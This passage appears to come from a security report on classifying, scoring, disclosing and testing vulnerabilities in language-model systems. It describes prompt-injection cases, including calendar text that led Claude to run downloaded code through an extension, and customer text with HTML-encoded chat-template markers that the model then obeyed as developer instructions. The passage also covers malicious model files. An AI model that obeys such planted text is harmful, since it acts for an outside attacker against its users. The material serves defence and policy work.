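The opposing case is that people who depend on a flawed model or service may need to act even when they have nothing to patch. Suppose a company rents an assistant and reads in the news that attackers could have extracted its employees' chats. The company may need to check its logs, warn customers or switch off a feature, and it can do this faster if the supplier, the auditors and the security team all use the same name for the flaw.

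Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, argues that without identifiers, findings are scattered across blogs and separate advisories, suppliers label the same problem differently, and scanners lack a defined set of flaws to look for. Keller's examples include seven ChatGPT issues that could leak personal data, a type of flaw that typically gets no identifier. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* similarly calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program.

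Identifiers would not solve all of this. A customer's scanner can't inspect a supplier's servers, and Expel found that scanners covered only 44% of the highlighted Claude flaws that had identifiers.

NVIDIA and Keller disagree mainly about what an identifier is for. NVIDIA wants it to lead to a fix, while Keller wants people to be able to track a problem even if no patch will ever exist. The CVE rules give Keller some support, since their reason for numbering doubtful cases is that people can then identify and discuss them.

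OpenAI's policy is closer to NVIDIA's view. OpenAI (2025) generally issues identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels.

Excluding jailbreaks fits the CVE rules, because a user who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text has not usually breached anyone's security. OpenAI's policy on server flaws is harder to reconcile with the rule against deciding solely on the type of technology. OpenAI could reply that the word "generally" allows exceptions, and that customers don't need to act once it has repaired a server. If a server flaw becomes public and OpenAI declines to assign it a CVE ID, the decision should pass to a Root.

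Other large suppliers do assign CVE identifiers to flaws in hosted services that require no action from customers. Amazon issued one for a flaw in Kiro Web. According to the CVE Board, Google has also adopted the practice for cloud flaws, following a Microsoft initiative from June 2024. The CVE rules provide a tag for records that cover only hosted services, so customers who want to see only flaws they have to patch can filter these records out.

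### An altered summary and a stolen record

Microsoft classifies prompt injections by what the attacker can do with them. Its severity table for AI systems, which Microsoft uses as a guide when sorting reports, includes these entries:

| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf, with no click | Critical |
| Do the same after one or more clicks | Important |
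| Only influence the model's output | Content-related issue, assessed separately |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

When Microsoft introduced its severity classification for AI vulnerabilities in 2023, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that the ability to inject text is not in itself a vulnerability. A manipulated response that only the attacker sees was out of scope.

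The first hard case is an injection that only changes a summary. Suppose a supplier emails a new contract with planted text, and an office assistant summarises it as a renewal on the same terms although the price has doubled. Under Microsoft's table, this would probably be a content issue because the attacker has stolen nothing. But if a manager signs because of the summary, the injection has caused a loss of integrity, which the CVE definition covers. The same is true for the recruiter whose system gives a CV a false score.

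Altered output can reasonably be treated as a vulnerability if a person or program will act on it without seeing the original, such as a score that leads a system to automatically reject the other candidates. An altered summary shown above the full contract is mostly a nuisance, because the reader can check it against the contract.

An injection that steals data is easier to classify because it harms confidentiality. GitLab's flaw, which could leak a private task entry, has a CVE identifier. Microsoft would rate such a theft critical or important, depending on whether the victim had to click.

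Not all CNAs agree with Microsoft about system prompts. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck issued an identifier for a flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, that lets logged-in users extract the assistant's hidden instructions. It scored the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 4.0. If the prompt contains no secrets, as a baseline should require, Microsoft's approach wastes less time.

### A malicious model file

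A report of a malicious model file may involve two separate problems, the file and the software that opened it.

If a model file runs code because the loader failed to stop it, the loader has a vulnerability. A flaw in PyTorch's supposedly safe loading setting received a CVE identifier for this reason. Updating PyTorch protects users from every file that exploits the flaw, so the identifier points them to a fix.

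A malicious model file may not itself count as a vulnerability. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code, so a model written as an attack from the start is malware. If someone has altered a genuine product to make it malicious, the CNA may choose to count it. This second rule seems to cover altered copies of well-known models, as well as NVIDIA's poisoned weights.

The company running the records assistant should stop loading the file and find out where else it has used it, without waiting for a CNA to decide. The file's hash is more useful for that search than a CVE identifier because it identifies the exact copy.

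### The Claude Desktop Extensions dispute

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install on their computers with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with full privileges on the machine. On 9 February 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that combined two of them, a calendar connector and an extension that can run commands.

In LayerX's test, a user asked Claude to check recent calendar events and deal with them. One event contained plainly worded instructions to download some code and run it, and Claude passed these to the second extension, which carried them out. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity. LayerX argues that calendar text should never reach a program that can run code unless the user has explicitly agreed, and that Claude has no fixed safeguard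 to prevent this. LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it at the time.

Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised users to be as careful with them as with any third-party software. LayerX researcher Roy Paz replied that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, but that their suppliers do not see themselves as responsible for users' security if that data is compromised. He called for a shared responsibility model that specifies who secures each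 layer.

Anthropic can cite the CVE rule that well-understood changes to default settings by an authorised user should not count as vulnerabilities, while LayerX can cite the rule that surprising security behaviour in a default configuration should. Whether this case counts depends partly on how ordinary users come to turn off the prompts, which neither company's account covers.

Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is less convincing. Someone who installs a program trusts its maker, but this attack can work even if the makers of both extensions are honest, because the instructions come from whoever wrote the calendar event. A user who lets Claude run commands has not obviously agreed to let that person run them too, so LayerX has the better case for calling this a vulnerability.

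The severity score matters less here. Monachus Solutions (2026) lists the values used to reach the score of 10, including no user interaction. The user had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar, but counting that as interaction would only lower the score to 9.6.

Anthropic was not a CNA at the time. Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that it became one on 28 July 2026. It would now normally be the first to decide whether a similar report deserves an identifier. A company that uses the extensions still has to decide for itself how to handle the risk. It can keep the calendar connector and the command-running extension on separate machines, or require a confirmation prompt before every command.

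### What CWE-1427 can and cannot identify

CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions.

The guidance for using this label is narrower than the label sounds, and does not cover all prompt injection. According to GCVE's copy of the entry, a different type might fit better if the main problem is jailbreaking, or if the product took text from a third party that it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. The records assistant's most serious threat might therefore belong under a different type.

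By early December 2026, only 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427, and at least one appears to cite it by mistake. That record describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that let a logged-in user run code with administrator rights, and it has no apparent connection with language models. The number of these records is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. CWE-1427 is still useful in a company's own register, where staff can apply it consistently and note whether the injection was direct or indirect.

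### Scoring the data theft

CVSS 3.1 calculates a base score from eight judgements about a flaw. Suppose an earlier version of the records assistant drafts a reply as soon as an enquiry arrives, and a preview program on the server fetches any images in the draft. A stranger could then use prompt injection to send customer records to an outside server without anyone clicking anything.

The attack works over the network (CVSS weight 0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), and requires neither a login (0.85) nor any action by a user (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and integrity and availability are unaffected.

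The last judgement is scope. The scope changes if a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, meaning a separate system that controls access to its own resources. The calculation is:

```
Exploitability            = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85   = 3.887

Impact, scope unchanged   = 6.42 × 0.56                        = 3.595
Score                     = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

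Impact, scope changed     = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029)
                            − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15          = 3.993
Score                     = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, rounded up to 8.6
```

Scorers can reasonably disagree about whether the scope has changed. One could argue that it has, because the flaw is in the assistant and the stolen records are in a database with its own access controls. Another could reply that the attack did not cross any boundary the database enforces, because the database let the assistant's account read those records.

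Professional scorers disagree about this too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 04/23/2026* (2026) includes a flaw for which GitHub marked the scope as changed, while NIST marked it as unchanged and gave the reason "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." This suggests that a baseline should require anyone who marks the scope as changed to name the boundary crossed.

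Two other judgements move the score even further:

| Judgement about the attack | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No user action, low complexity | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| A member of staff must click to get the draft | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| No user action, high complexity | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The NCSC's 14-day deadline for fixes applies to flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, so these choices can affect whether a company has to meet it. If staff have to click to get a draft, whether the deadline applies depends entirely on the judgement about scope.

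### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Its Attack Complexity metric is either low or high, depending on the conditions the attack requires.

Suppose one injection works on half of all attempts and another on one attempt in 500. A scorer could rate both as low complexity and give both the same score of 7.5. An attacker with a single try is far more likely to succeed with the first. But with 1,000 tries through a public form, the weaker injection has about an 86% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.998^1000). With ten tries, the chance is 2%. These figures assume independent attempts, which is only roughly true because wording that fails once may keep failing. Limiting the number of enquiries could therefore greatly reduce the risk without changing the score.

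A scorer might rate attack complexity as high because the attack depends partly on luck, but that would lower the score to 5.9 even if the attacker can easily retry. The GitLab flaw is rated high complexity with unchanged scope. It scores 6.4, which is below the NCSC's threshold, even though it exposes private data.

CVSS 4.0 adds a metric for whether an attack depends on conditions that the attacker does not control. Amazon marked such conditions as present for Kiro Web, which scores 7.5 under version 4.0 and 8.8 under 3.1, although the two formulas also differ in other ways. The new metric has only two values, so it can't express a rate either. A score also can't reflect later changes to a hosted model if the supplier makes them without changing the product's version number.

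The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* suggests that AI laboratories that look for flaws in other people's software add an SSVC analysis, which considers factors such as whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether an attacker can automate the attack. This would help a company decide what to fix first, but the company would still have to measure how often the attack succeeds. The success rate is only useful if it is reported with the model's version, the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

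### What the public databases miss

Few CVE records involve attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classified roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in AI software. The remaining third, 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks such as manipulating a model's inputs or training data. Disclosures of these attacks have become more frequent since 2024.

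This does not clearly support NVIDIA's view that the real flaws are in the surrounding software, because the study could only count flaws that somebody had numbered, and suppliers often decline to number flaws outside that software. The count for the smaller category is also sensitive to errors. If the agents wrongly put one in 200 ordinary records in this category, they would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the roughly 670 the study found.

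Even a flaw with a CVE number may now have an incomplete entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would do this only for flaws that meet certain criteria. The rest are still listed, but are labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

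NIST made the change because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It processed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025 but still fell behind. AlgeriaTech lists the three groups that keep priority: flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as products with elevated privileges.

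A flaw in a small open-source gateway or workflow builder might not fall into any of these groups until attackers have used it. Until then, a scanner that relies on NIST's product lists could miss it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so fewer flaws will get a second opinion like the one on scope. The only score may come from the supplier, which has an interest in a low one. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and lets users request an analysis by email.

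A baseline should therefore not make a deadline depend on whether NIST has scored a flaw. CVE Program (2026) reports that Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told a forum in July that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a particular organisation should fix it first.

### A decision procedure for the baseline

For each report about the records assistant, the company could follow these steps:

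1. Write down what the attacker gained that the company had not allowed. If the attacker only saw strange text in their own session, record a content issue and stop. If the output changed for somebody else, check whether a person or program would act on it without seeing the original.
2. Find the component that needs fixing. Give every vulnerability a number in the company's own register, whether or not it has a CVE identifier. If the fault is in a supplier's product, report it and ask for an identifier.
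3. Repeat the attack and record the success rate, along with the versions of the model and chat template.
4. Have two people score the flaw separately under CVSS 3.1. Anyone who marks the scope as changed names the boundary. If the attacker can retry freely, a low success rate does not justify high complexity. The higher score sets the deadline.
5. Treat a flaw with no published score as a 7 until someone in the company has scored it. If a stranger can use the flaw to steal other people's data without a login, block the route the same day and finish the fix within 72 hours, whatever the score.
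6. If a supplier declines to fix the flaw, keep the entry open until the company has removed the risky feature or the owner of the residual risk has accepted it in writing.

These steps would sort some typical reports as follows:

| Report | Classification | CVE identifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member gets the model to repeat its system prompt, which contains no secrets | Content issue | No | None |
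| An enquiry adds a false promise of a refund, and staff send the draft without noticing | Vulnerability (integrity), scoring about 4.3 | No, because the company never released the assistant | None fixed |
| An enquiry makes the application send out another customer's details | Vulnerability (confidentiality) | No, for the same reason | Block the same day; fix within 72 hours |
| The inference server runs code hidden in a chat template | Vulnerability in the supplier's product | Yes | 14 days, or 72 hours from a KEV listing |
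| The downloaded model turns out to be a tampered copy | Supply-chain compromise | Possibly | Stop using the file the same day |

A severity score can understate how urgently a flaw needs fixing. The refund promise scores 4.3, which carries no deadline, but a company that had to honour a few hundred such promises would want to fix the flaw quickly. The owner of the residual risk should be able to shorten any deadline, but should have to give written reasons for extending one.

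## Receiving, fixing and disclosing vulnerability reports

Someone has to find a flaw in the records assistant and report it to the right person before the company can classify or score it. Ordinary software has a well-tested procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw and everyone publishes at an agreed time. The procedure also works for language-model systems, with some changes to how a company reproduces a flaw and decides that it is fixed. But in 2025, more than a third of AI suppliers had no public way to receive a report.

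### From the first report to publication

Two international standards describe how to handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a supplier's dealings with outsiders, including receiving reports and publishing advisories (notices about a flaw and its remedy). ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the organisation, from verifying the report to releasing a fix and following up. Together they lead to roughly the sequence below, with suggested deadlines for the records assistant.

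1. Publish a contact address and a scope, as part of the disclosure policy that ETSI requires. The scope names the systems people may test.
2. Promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. They should use test accounts, stop as soon as they see someone else's data, and keep the flaw private until the agreed date.
3. Acknowledge each report within two working days and name the person handling it.
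4. Reproduce the flaw within five working days.
5. Find out who can fix it, and tell them.
6. Reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by switching off a feature.
7. Fix the flaw by the deadline for its severity.
8. Retest with the original attack and with variations on it.
9. Tell everyone downstream who has to act, such as other users of the same software.
10. Publish an advisory on the agreed date and credit the reporter, if the reporter wants that.

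Language models make even receiving reports difficult. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that AI developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. A false refund promise in a draft could be a security flaw or just a model's mistake, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The company should take all reports at one address and sort them itself.

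A promise of legal protection binds only the company that makes it. If the company rented a hosted model, anyone testing the assistant would also be testing the supplier's model, and the supplier's terms might forbid that. Test attacks can remain after the test ends, as the planted lead in SalesBleed did. The policy should therefore ask researchers to list every enquiry they sent, so that the company can delete them.

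Reproducing a reported attack can take more attempts than usual. An attack that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10), so a team that gave up after ten tries would wrongly dismiss about a third of such reports. The team would need 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The reporter can help by sending the exact text, the number of attempts and successes, the model's version and the time of the test.

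The time matters because the supplier of a hosted model can change it without notice. If the attack then stops working, the company doesn't know whether the supplier fixed the flaw or the change only stopped that wording of the attack. A later change could also make the attack work again. Companies that rent a model should use a fixed, dated version if the supplier offers one, and rerun old attacks whenever the version changes. The records assistant mostly avoids this problem because its model file changes only when the company replaces it.

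Interim mitigations are easy to mistake for fixes. Blocking the reported phrase, like any deny-list, can miss reworded attacks, so the company should use the block for only a few days and keep the report open. Somebody who did not write the fix should write the new attack variations for the retest.

Publication is hardest when several suppliers' models share a flaw. If one supplier fixes its model and publishes the details, attackers can try the same attack on the others. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the affected suppliers and agree with them on a single publication date. If some still have no fix by then, the advisory can explain how the flaw works and which settings are safest without including the attack itself.

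### A flaw with three possible owners

Suppose the application code now sends its messages to the inference server through the gateway, as many companies do to make switching models easy. A customer reports that a reply to one of their enquiries promised a refund that the company does not offer.

The customer had typed the chat template's marker for a developer's message into the enquiry, with its punctuation written as HTML character codes. The application code removes copies of the marker but did not recognise this encoded one. The gateway turned the codes back into punctuation and passed the message on. The inference server read the marker as genuine, and the model treated the customer's next sentence as an instruction from the developer.

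The company's programmers say the gateway must be at fault because the text contained no marker when it left their code. The gateway's maintainer replies that the conversion is a documented feature and that a model should not obey customers. The model's supplier points out that it instructs developers in its documentation to keep markers out of customers' text.

All three statements are true, so an argument by email could go on for weeks. It is quicker to build a test copy of the system, change one component at a time and send the enquiry 40 times in each arrangement. The results might look like this (the figures are invented, like the system):

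| Arrangement | Drafts with a false promise, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| As reported | 26 |
| Gateway's conversion switched off | 2 |
| Application code decodes the enquiry before removing markers | 1 |
| Another supplier's model, with the marker changed to match | 23 |

Changing the model hardly helps, but either the company or the gateway's maintainer could fix most of the problem. The few attacks that still succeed are ordinary prompt injections, which sometimes work without a forged marker.

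The company should act first, because its customers are receiving the false replies and it can switch off the conversion the same day. It then reports the conversion to the gateway's maintainer, since anyone else who removes markers before the gateway has the same weakness. The report includes the results, a short automated test and a proposed patch. The company also sends a copy to the model's supplier, which might add a warning about encoded markers to its documentation.

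During the retest, a colleague tries ten other ways of disguising the marker, and two get through, because the company had blocked one disguise without fixing the underlying weakness. A better fix is for the inference server to count the developer's markers in the finished prompt. The application sends one developer's message per request, so the server can refuse any prompt with more than one marker, however the attacker disguised the extra one.

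The company also searches its sent replies for similar promises and writes to the customers who received them. The maintainer publishes an advisory with the corrected version of the gateway. If the maintainer never answers, the company can take the report to CERT/CC.

A baseline can prevent most disputes of this kind by requiring whoever receives a report to keep it open until somebody else has accepted it in writing. Even then, the operator should keep its own mitigation in place until it has tested the other party's fix.

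### What 264 AI vendors' policies accept

The best evidence on how AI suppliers handle vulnerability reports is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). They combined lists of AI products in nine categories from the market analyst Gartner into a list of 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI applications and data-science platforms. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy on bug-bounty platforms, in search engines, on the company's website and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact.

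No public reporting channel was found at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

The study then counted which types of AI problem those policies accept. These are some of the results:

| Type of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
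|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection is in scope in 71% of the policies that mention it, and jailbreaking in 27% of those that mention it. Of all 264 companies, at most ten, or under 4%, explicitly invited reports of prompt injection.

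Many more vendors would probably accept a report of an AI vulnerability than say so in their policies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A researcher who read only the policy would not know that, and might reasonably decide not to spend a week on a report.

The companies that exclude AI problems usually say the behaviour is expected, does no demonstrable harm or can't be reproduced consistently. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Inconsistent reproduction is a poor reason to exclude prompt injection, because attackers can retry.

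Policies that mention AI are also more complete in other ways. About two-thirds of them offer researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31%. This may be because companies with experienced security teams were the first to add AI to their policies.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the model so that researchers can report to the developer directly. Their data end in August 2025, and at least one major policy has changed since then.

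### Widening disclosure beyond security flaws

Some researchers want disclosure to cover much more than security. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own disclosure framework. Participants at a workshop that year called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. In 2025, Longpre and others developed these ideas into a proposal.

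The proposal defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives biased answers could therefore have a reportable flaw even if no attacker is involved.

In 2026 the group released a working version of the reporting system, FLARE-AI. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material may be a crime, so the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. Everyone else fills in between six and about 30 fields, and can send the same report to several developers, coordinators and databases.

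To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and most asked for the model's name but had no separate field for its version or how the reporter had accessed it. Developers said they needed those details because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

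FLARE-AI would help most with shared flaws, but its handling of them is unfinished. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say the demonstration version delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. SAFE, a separate proposal from an industry group, would give organisations a confidential channel for incidents involving AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

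OpenAI has widened its programme more cautiously. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. General jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme should not have to start again.

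The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Luck also affects the result, because an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would fall below the threshold in about 38% of ten-try tests. The records assistant's policy should include a request for a measured success rate but no minimum.

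There are at least two objections to accepting everything FLARE-AI would accept. OpenAI argued in its earlier policy that problems with models suit bug bounties badly because nobody can fix them directly. This is a good reason not to pay a bounty for each one, but a company could still count the reports and use them in training the next model. A stronger objection is that people disagree about what counts as bad behaviour. Two assessors can usually agree on whether a stranger has read a customer's record, but might never agree on whether an answer was biased.

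Sending one report to many organisations also means that more people know about an unfixed flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that central collections of flaws could attract attackers. FLARE-AI does not store reports, though the organisations that receive them presumably do.

The sensible compromise is to accept all reports at one address but apply the security deadlines only to those that qualify as vulnerabilities. Complaints about tone or bias go to whoever is responsible for the model's quality.

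### More reports than people can check

Any company that opens a reporting channel now has to expect AI-written reports. The free data-transfer program curl runs on billions of devices, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026. ITPro (2026) reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours and none described a real vulnerability. According to LWN, Stenberg had already tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public.

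By May the problem had become the volume of good reports. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Ending the bounty may have discouraged people looking for easy money, but it did not reduce the work, because maintainers have to fix the problem a valid report describes instead of just closing the report.

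Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Madison Ficorilli of GitHub described a similar change at a conference in August. Most AI-generated reports in the first four months of the year were inaccurate, but most since then have been valid. The remaining bad reports are so convincing that changing the code can be easier than proving them wrong. GitHub had issued more than 7,000 CVE identifiers by then, which Ficorilli believed was already a record for one year.

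The CVE Program held a forum on the subject in July. It said that some participants were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and many mentioned duplicates, backlogs and burnout, while a minority had noticed no meaningful change. Participants chose to attend and described their own experience, so these accounts don't measure the whole industry. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against alarm, because a growing list of vulnerabilities partly reflects better detection and few of them need urgent action. His argument is useful to companies deciding which patches to install, but volunteers who handle the reports still have to read every one to find the urgent ones.

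Maintainers at the forum asked for short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, if possible, a patch. The company can ask for the same things in its policy for the records assistant. It could also replay each reported attack automatically, 30 times, against a test copy containing invented customers, so that staff start with a success rate rather than a long, confident report. If the company uses a model to sort incoming reports, those reports are untrusted content too, and one may contain instructions to mark it as urgent.

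The CVE Program is also trying to make the largest AI companies do more of the checking. It has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue identifiers for flaws their models find in certain software made by others. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review. Under the CVE Program's rules, the companies must:

- have a person validate each finding and supply evidence that others can reproduce;
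- leave the decision to the software's supplier if the supplier can issue identifiers itself;
- notify the supplier before publishing;
- propose a fix or mitigation where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one;
- refrain from issuing an identifier if the flaw has no meaningful relevance in real use.

If the supplier can't issue identifiers and no other authority has issued one, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours. That is very little time for a volunteer project that already receives a report a day, although under the rules the companies should also avoid exposing unfixed flaws. The requirement for human validation should help more, because the company that finds the flaws must do some of the checking. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Program's board, told the August conference that she did not think the programme could keep up at this point. Other officials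 there were confident it would find a way to grow.

### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" (hardware and software that can connect to a device or network) to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and about severe incidents that affect the products' security. Manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability under these rules if a researcher has only demonstrated it privately.

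The manufacturer sends one notification through a central platform to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
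| Final report | Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | Within a month of the full notification |

The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a "reasonable degree of certainty", according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers also have to inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Fines for breaking the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

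The Act's definition of a vulnerability probably includes prompt injection. But a manufacturer may never become reasonably certain that an attack happened if it looks like normal use in the logs, so the duty to report depends partly on how well the manufacturer can investigate.

Hosted AI services are often outside the Act. The Commission's guidance, which is not legally binding, excludes software that runs remotely and that people merely access, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. A chatbot used only through a web browser is therefore normally exempt. An app that people install on their phones is covered, and so is the remote processing behind it if three conditions hold:

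1. the processing happens at a distance from the product;
2. the product could not perform one of its functions without it;
3. the manufacturer designed and developed it, or somebody did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

If an AI laboratory offers the same chatbot on a website and in its own phone app, the servers behind the app probably meet all three conditions. An attack on those servers could then be reportable because of the app, even though the website alone would be exempt. It is less certain whether the same applies to a small company whose app uses a model rented from that laboratory, because the company did not develop the model and may not be responsible for how the laboratory developed it.

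Services that fall outside the Act may still have duties under other EU laws. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) mentions NIS2, which covers many digital service providers, and DORA, which covers technology used in finance.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that giving software away does not normally count as placing it on the market, so a volunteer who maintains a free gateway is not its manufacturer. A company that sells a product containing that gateway is the manufacturer of the whole product. The seller has to notify the authorities of an exploited flaw in the gateway only if attackers exploited it in the seller's own product. Either way, the seller must handle the vulnerability and tell the gateway's maintainer, unless the maintainer already knows. TechTarget lists open-source stewards, organisations that support free software used commercially, among those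 with reporting duties.

The company that built the records assistant never supplied it to anyone else, so it has no duty to report under the Act. But if the assistant leaked customers' details, the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, could apply. It requires an organisation to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This deadline applies whether the cause was prompt injection, a faulty gateway or an email to the wrong address.

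### US state laws on critical safety incidents

Some US states also require AI companies to report incidents, but for a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's law will give large developers 72 hours, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

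These laws mainly address catastrophic risks. In California, critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A prompt injection that leaked a few thousand customer records would not normally qualify, and the company behind the records assistant is also not a frontier developer. A laboratory could have a critical safety incident under California law without any vulnerability in a product sold in Europe.

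A company that has duties under several of these laws should list those duties in its incident plan, along with the event that starts each deadline. The person named to make weekend shutdown decisions could also decide when the company is certain enough to send the first warning.

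## Testing a system against the baseline

Outsiders report only the flaws they happen to find, so the company also has to run its own tests of the records assistant before launch and after every significant change. A tester can check whether the system meets most of the baseline's requirements with a yes or no, but can measure resistance to prompt injection only as the share of attacks that succeed. Even if that share is low, the system is weakly protected against an attacker who is more patient or inventive than the tester.

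### Yes-or-no checks and measured rates

A report that combines yes-or-no checks and injection attempts into one pass rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose a supplier runs 900 configuration checks, which all pass, and 100 injection attempts, of which ten succeed. The supplier can truthfully advertise that its product passed 99% of its security tests, even though one injection attempt in ten succeeded. Adding 9,000 easy checks that also pass would raise the figure to 99.9%.

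Reporting a yes-or-no check as a percentage is just as misleading. Code normally treats the same address the same way every time. If a link filter blocks 299 of 300 test addresses, it scores 99.7%, but an attacker who finds the one that gets through can keep using it. The Salesforce filter in SalesBleed failed this way because it consistently mishandled certain domain endings.

Trying a few addresses isn't enough for a yes-or-no check either, because an address that wasn't tried might not be blocked. The assessor should first read the rule to see that it blocks every address that isn't on the list of allowed addresses, and then try some addresses to see that the running system follows the rule.

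### What a clean test proves

Suppose each injection attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
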